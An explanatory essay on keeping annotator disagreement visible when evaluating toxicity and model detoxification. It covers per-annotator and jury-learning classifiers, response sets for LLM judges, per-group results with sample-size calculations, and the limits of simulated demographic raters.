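A simple way to preserve disagreement is to train a classifier to predict what share of annotators will choose each label. Researchers can do this by including each comment in the training data once for every label it received. A comment with three "toxic" and two "not toxic" labels then appears five times, three times as "toxic" and twice as "not toxic". With cross-entropy loss, this has the same effect as training on the fraction 0.6, so classifiers trained on the fractions in Civil Comments already work this way.

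A predicted share doesn't identify the people who object. If the share is 20%, the objectors could be a fifth of every group or all the members of one small group.

### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a classifier with a separate output for each annotator. BERT, an older language model from Google, turns a post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small extra layer for each annotator predicts that person's label from the list. During training, the penalty for a post depends only on the predictions for annotators who labelled it, but every annotator's labels help to train BERT, which the layers share. A user who needs a single label for a new post can take a majority vote of the predictions.

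They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three annotators labelling each post. The new classifier predicted the majority label slightly better than one trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100 against 57.3. It took 22 minutes to train, compared with 20 for the majority-label classifier. Training a separate model for each annotator took 158 minutes and gave worse results, because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

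Ignoring the majority label during training can help a model predict it, probably because different annotators read different posts. Two posts with the same slur can therefore get opposite majority labels, while each person's own labels are more consistent. On a set of Reddit comments labelled for six emotions, however, the method did better on two emotions and worse on four, with largely overlapping ranges.

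The variance of the separate outputs also estimates how much the annotators disagree. For the post "Are the democrats guilty of treason?", 7 of the 18 outputs predicted "hate speech", so the variance is 7/18 × 11/18, or 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. On average, the variance was 0.05 when the predicted majority label was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. A researcher could therefore use the variance to choose which of a detoxified model's texts people should read first. But the classifier can only predict the judgments of its 18 annotators.

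### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user of a classifier decide whose opinions it predicts. The user chooses the composition of an imaginary jury, for example six women and six men, half of them Black. The system draws annotators with those characteristics from the training data, predicts how each would rate the text, and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this for many juries of the same composition and reports the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

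Eighteen moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries that judge whether comments are toxic. The share of non-White people on their juries was 2.9 times the share in the training data, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone.

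The composition of the jury can determine the size of an intervention's reported improvement. With a jury split evenly between groups A and B, the reported figure would fall from 40% to 25% instead of from 52% to 22%. With a jury made up only of group B, it would rise from 20% to 30%.

However, the jurors' votes are predictions from a model trained on comments written by people. If that model is inaccurate on text from a steered language model, every juror's vote can be wrong in the same direction. Jury learning specifies whose opinions a score is meant to predict, but researchers still have to check the predictions against the judgments of real readers.

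In their survey, Xu and Jurgens describe a shift in the field from predicting one correct label to predicting the labels of individuals, then of groups, and recently the whole distribution of labels. Newer models often represent each annotator as a point in a shared space, which lets them handle thousands of people who each labelled only a few texts. Testing has advanced less than modelling. According to the survey, researchers who evaluate such models for fairness usually report differences between groups without stating what result would be fair.

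### When one reader finds several answers reasonable

All these methods treat each rater as having a single answer, but a rater may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable answers for a text. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual forced choice with response sets, in which raters tick every answer they find reasonable.

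Suppose that 30 of 100 raters accept only "toxic" as a label for a text, 30 accept only "not toxic", and 40 accept either. If each rater must choose one label, and three-quarters of those who accept either choose "not toxic", 40 raters will choose "toxic", although 70 consider it a reasonable answer. The count would also be 40 if 40 raters were sure the text was toxic and 60 were sure it wasn't.

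This causes problems when researchers use human labels to choose a language model as an automatic judge. A judge that interprets texts the same way as the raters, but leans towards "toxic" in unclear cases, will seem too strict. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that common measures of agreement then became unreliable for choosing a judge. Collecting three ratings per text instead of one helped more than any other change they tried. With one rating, the decision to allow or block a text differed from that of the whole rater population 30% of the time. When they added a "maybe" option, one rating per text worked as well as three.

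Guerdan and colleagues also compared five language models from 2024 and earlier as judges of toxicity in Civil Comments. The dataset's raters had to choose one label, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of all raters would accept that label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the raters' decisions best when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when it was 30% or 40%.

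Mistral Small's agreement with the raters rose from 6% to 100% as the assumption changed, probably because the model called nearly everything toxic. At 40%, a comment counts as toxic even if only one rater in six chose that label, since 1/6 + 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.5. It is impossible to tell from the published labels which assumption is right, and therefore which judge is better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the study, covers 11 tasks and nine models. In that version, judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

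### A result for each group

If researchers keep the groups apart, the result of an intervention is a list of changes. For each group *g*, the change is

$$\Delta_g = r_g^{\text{after}} - r_g^{\text{before}}$$

where $r_g$ is the rate at which members of the group object to the model's outputs. An invented result with 435 texts before and 435 after might look like this:

| Group | Before | After | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
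|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 8% | −12 | −16.5 to −7.5 |
| B | 10% | 5% | −5 | −8.5 to −1.5 |
| C | 6% | 8% | +2 | −1.4 to +5.4 |

Groups A and B are better off. The data do not show that group C is worse off, but an improvement of more than 1.4 points is unlikely.

The list should come with the share of outputs that stay contested, meaning that most readers in one group object and most readers in another do not. Suppose that before the intervention, most readers in every group object to 8% of outputs, and the groups are split over another 6%. Afterwards, the figures are 1% and 6%. The intervention has removed most of the outputs that every group objected to, but the contested share has not changed. Contested outputs now make up 86% of those that any group objects to, up from 43%.

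Having few raters per group inflates the contested share. If 30% of the people in each of two groups would object to a text, the majorities among five raters from each group will differ 27% of the time, even though the groups have identical views. To estimate this effect, researchers can randomly split one group's raters into two halves and count how often the halves' majorities differ.

### A study design

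Researchers could get such results by extending the blinded comparison that tests for measurement invariance, in which the original and modified models receive the same prompts. They would add prompts on topics where they expect damage, have several raters from each group judge each text, and let raters answer "could be either".

The researchers should name the groups and the main comparison before they see any ratings. If they test eight groups at the usual 5% level and the intervention has no effect on any of them, they have about a one in three chance of finding at least one "significant" change.

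A multilevel model can then estimate each group's change:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_g + b_g A + u_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{prompt}} + w_{\text{text}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that a rater from group *g* objects to a text, and *A* is 1 for texts written after the intervention and 0 for earlier ones. The group's starting level is $a_g$, and its change is $b_g$. The other terms allow for strict raters, provocative prompts and unusual texts. The model treats the raters, prompts and texts as samples from larger populations, so the intervals allow for the possibility that other members of the group might have answered differently. Without those terms, a fall in *p* from 10% to 5% corresponds to a $b_g$ of about −0.75.

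Researchers can also assume that the change is similar across groups and use data from the other groups to help estimate it for a small one. Xu and Jurgens call this partial pooling and find that the most successful models of annotators use it. It makes estimates more precise, but it can hide a group whose change differs from the others, which is what a study by group is meant to find.

Suppose the average change across groups is −8 points, with a standard deviation of 3 between groups. A small group's own ratings show a change of +2, with a standard error of 4. Partial pooling gives that result a weight of 3²/(3² + 4²), or 0.36, so the group's estimated change is −4.4. This estimate shows an improvement for people who objected slightly more often than before. Researchers should therefore publish the unpooled result next to the pooled one.

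### How many texts each group has to read

The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of independent texts needed in each condition:

$$n = \frac{\left[1.960\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The rates before and after are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\bar p$ is their average. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a fall from 10% to 5%, each group has to judge about 435 outputs from each model. Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 texts per setting, and Suau and colleagues used 100 pairs per model, in both cases across all raters.

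All groups can read the same 870 texts, so eight groups with one rating per text would need 6,960 ratings. Three ratings per text from each group would need 20,880, about half as many as Suvarna and colleagues collected for *ModelCitizens*. Repeated ratings of the same text add less information than ratings of new texts. If two group members' ratings correlate at 0.4, three ratings provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. But estimating the contested share well requires repeated ratings.

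Correcting for tests on eight groups raises the number of texts needed per model from 435 to about 710. Showing that one group's rate fell from 10% to 5% while another's stayed at 10% takes about 1,000 texts per model, because the difference between two changes contains the random error of both. The study also needs enough raters from each group. If the same three people read every text, it will measure their opinions precisely but provide little evidence about their group.

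### Language models as stand-ins for groups

Given these costs, researchers have tried asking a language model to answer as a member of a particular group would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models this way on the intimacy of tweets, the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings that members of the group gave.

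The measure is based on how far probability has to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For example, four women rated a comment about men who make laws about women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. When asked to answer as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which matched the women's most common answer but captured almost none of their disagreement. Its probability would have to move 1.3 steps on average to match the women's ratings. The maximum is 4 steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1.3/4, or 0.67.

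Without identity instructions, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Describing a group in the prompt moved the models' ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. The effect appeared only in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests this training may cause it. Averaged across groups, the prompts seemed to make little difference because the gains and losses cancelled out.

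Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reported more reassuring results in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They collected about 75,000 labels from three models and found that the models' agreement with annotators differed only slightly between groups. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one set of toxicity ratings. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with a person was how much people agreed with one another.

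The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues did not ask the models to imitate anyone, and they combined all non-white annotators into one group, which could hide differences between, say, Black and Asian annotators. Their main result is also a warning for anyone studying contested texts, because a model's label matches the fewest people on those texts.

Demographic information is more useful for predicting a group's average rating than an individual's. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three collections of ratings. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people who rated the same text. Giving a model raters' demographic information barely improved its predictions of individual ratings, but it reduced the squared error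 for group averages from 0.263 to 0.230.

This happens because individual quirks cancel out in an average. If they add an error of $\sigma^2$ to the prediction for one person, they add $\sigma^2/n$ to the prediction for the average of *n* people. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.20, and demographic information reduces the rest of the error from 0.03 to 0.02. For one person, the total error falls from 0.23 to 0.22, which is hard to notice. For the average of 20 people, it falls by a quarter, from 0.04 to 0.03.

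Despite these gains, simulated groups are still not a substitute for real ones. Even with demographic information, the correlation between predicted and actual group averages was only about 0.30. Wang and colleagues also average their results over all groups, and Occhipinti and colleagues showed that such an average can hide losses for minorities.

Simulated raters also disagree too little. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2, a model from 2023, play the six annotators of a set of tweets about Brexit. The human annotators had an alpha of 0.35, while the simulated ones had an alpha between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. A study that relied on simulated raters would underestimate the contested share. It is safer to use them to choose texts for human raters,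 because a mistake there wastes some effort but doesn't change the result.

### Objections to reporting by group

Demographic groups explain little of the variation between individuals, and Xu and Jurgens warn that modelling these groups can reinforce the boundaries between them and obscure the differences within them. Researchers could instead group annotators by how they label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains one output for each cluster of annotators who label similarly, which predicted labels better than either majority voting or a separate model for each person. Researchers could also group people by their beliefs, which predicted some ratings better than race did.

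Researchers can form clusters only after collecting ratings, and the people in a cluster may have nothing in common except how strictly they rate, so researchers cannot recruit a cluster's members for the next study or ask them what they want. Demographic categories are still useful when the concern is about a particular community, such as speakers of African American English.

Results can be reported by group even when a rule applies to every audience. A threat of violence, for example, is unacceptable even if most readers aren't bothered by it, and prescriptive guidelines exist to enforce such rules. A company can ban threats for everyone and still measure whether its intervention made the model more condescending to some of its users.

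A related objection is that a deployed model needs one policy. This is often true, but there are several ways to get from group results to one policy, and they can favour different interventions. In this invented example, group A makes up 80% of users:

| | Group A objects | Group B objects | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Intervention X | 8% | 12% | 8.8% |
| Intervention Y | 11% | 7% | 10.2% |

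A developer who wants the lowest average should choose X, but one who wants to avoid making any group worse off, or to get the lowest possible rate for whichever group objects most, should choose Y. A developer who saw only the averages would choose X without knowing that Y was better by the other two criteria.

The most serious worry about counting every view is that prejudiced ratings can make a harmful model look acceptable. In the study by Sap and colleagues, people with more racist beliefs found racist posts less offensive. If researchers treat this as one more valid perspective, a model that politely insults Black people could get a good result. But researchers can record these ratings without letting them decide whether the model is acceptable. Separate results for each group would show which readers don't object to the insults, whereas a pooled score would hide this in the average.

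### Whose judgment governs

Perspectivist methods can describe who objects to a text, but they cannot establish whose objection should count. Jury learning, for example, predicts the verdict of any jury its user selects. The moderators in the study gave more seats to groups that are often underrepresented, but someone else could choose a jury that tolerates racism, and the system might predict its verdicts just as accurately.

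Suvarna and colleagues argue that the standard for toxicity should be the labels given by the people a post is about, and they trained classifiers on those labels. Existing moderation tools and language models matched those labels only 63.6% of the time on average. Because accuracy depends on whose judgment is the standard, the same tools would have had a different accuracy against outsiders' labels.

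The choice is reasonable because members of the group bear the harm and are more likely to recognise a coded insult or a friendly use of a slur. But the rule doesn't always identify one group. A post in *ModelCitizens* tells women not to wear a hijab because it is "a symbol of oppression". The collection classes the post as being about Muslims, though it is also about women, and Muslim women may disagree with each other about the post. The rule also doesn't cover insults to an individual or swearing aimed at nobody.

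More ratings cannot settle these cases, so a company, a community or a legislature has to choose a rule. People can hold it responsible only if they know which rule it chose. Researchers can help by publishing each group's results before combining them, and by naming the rule they used to combine them.
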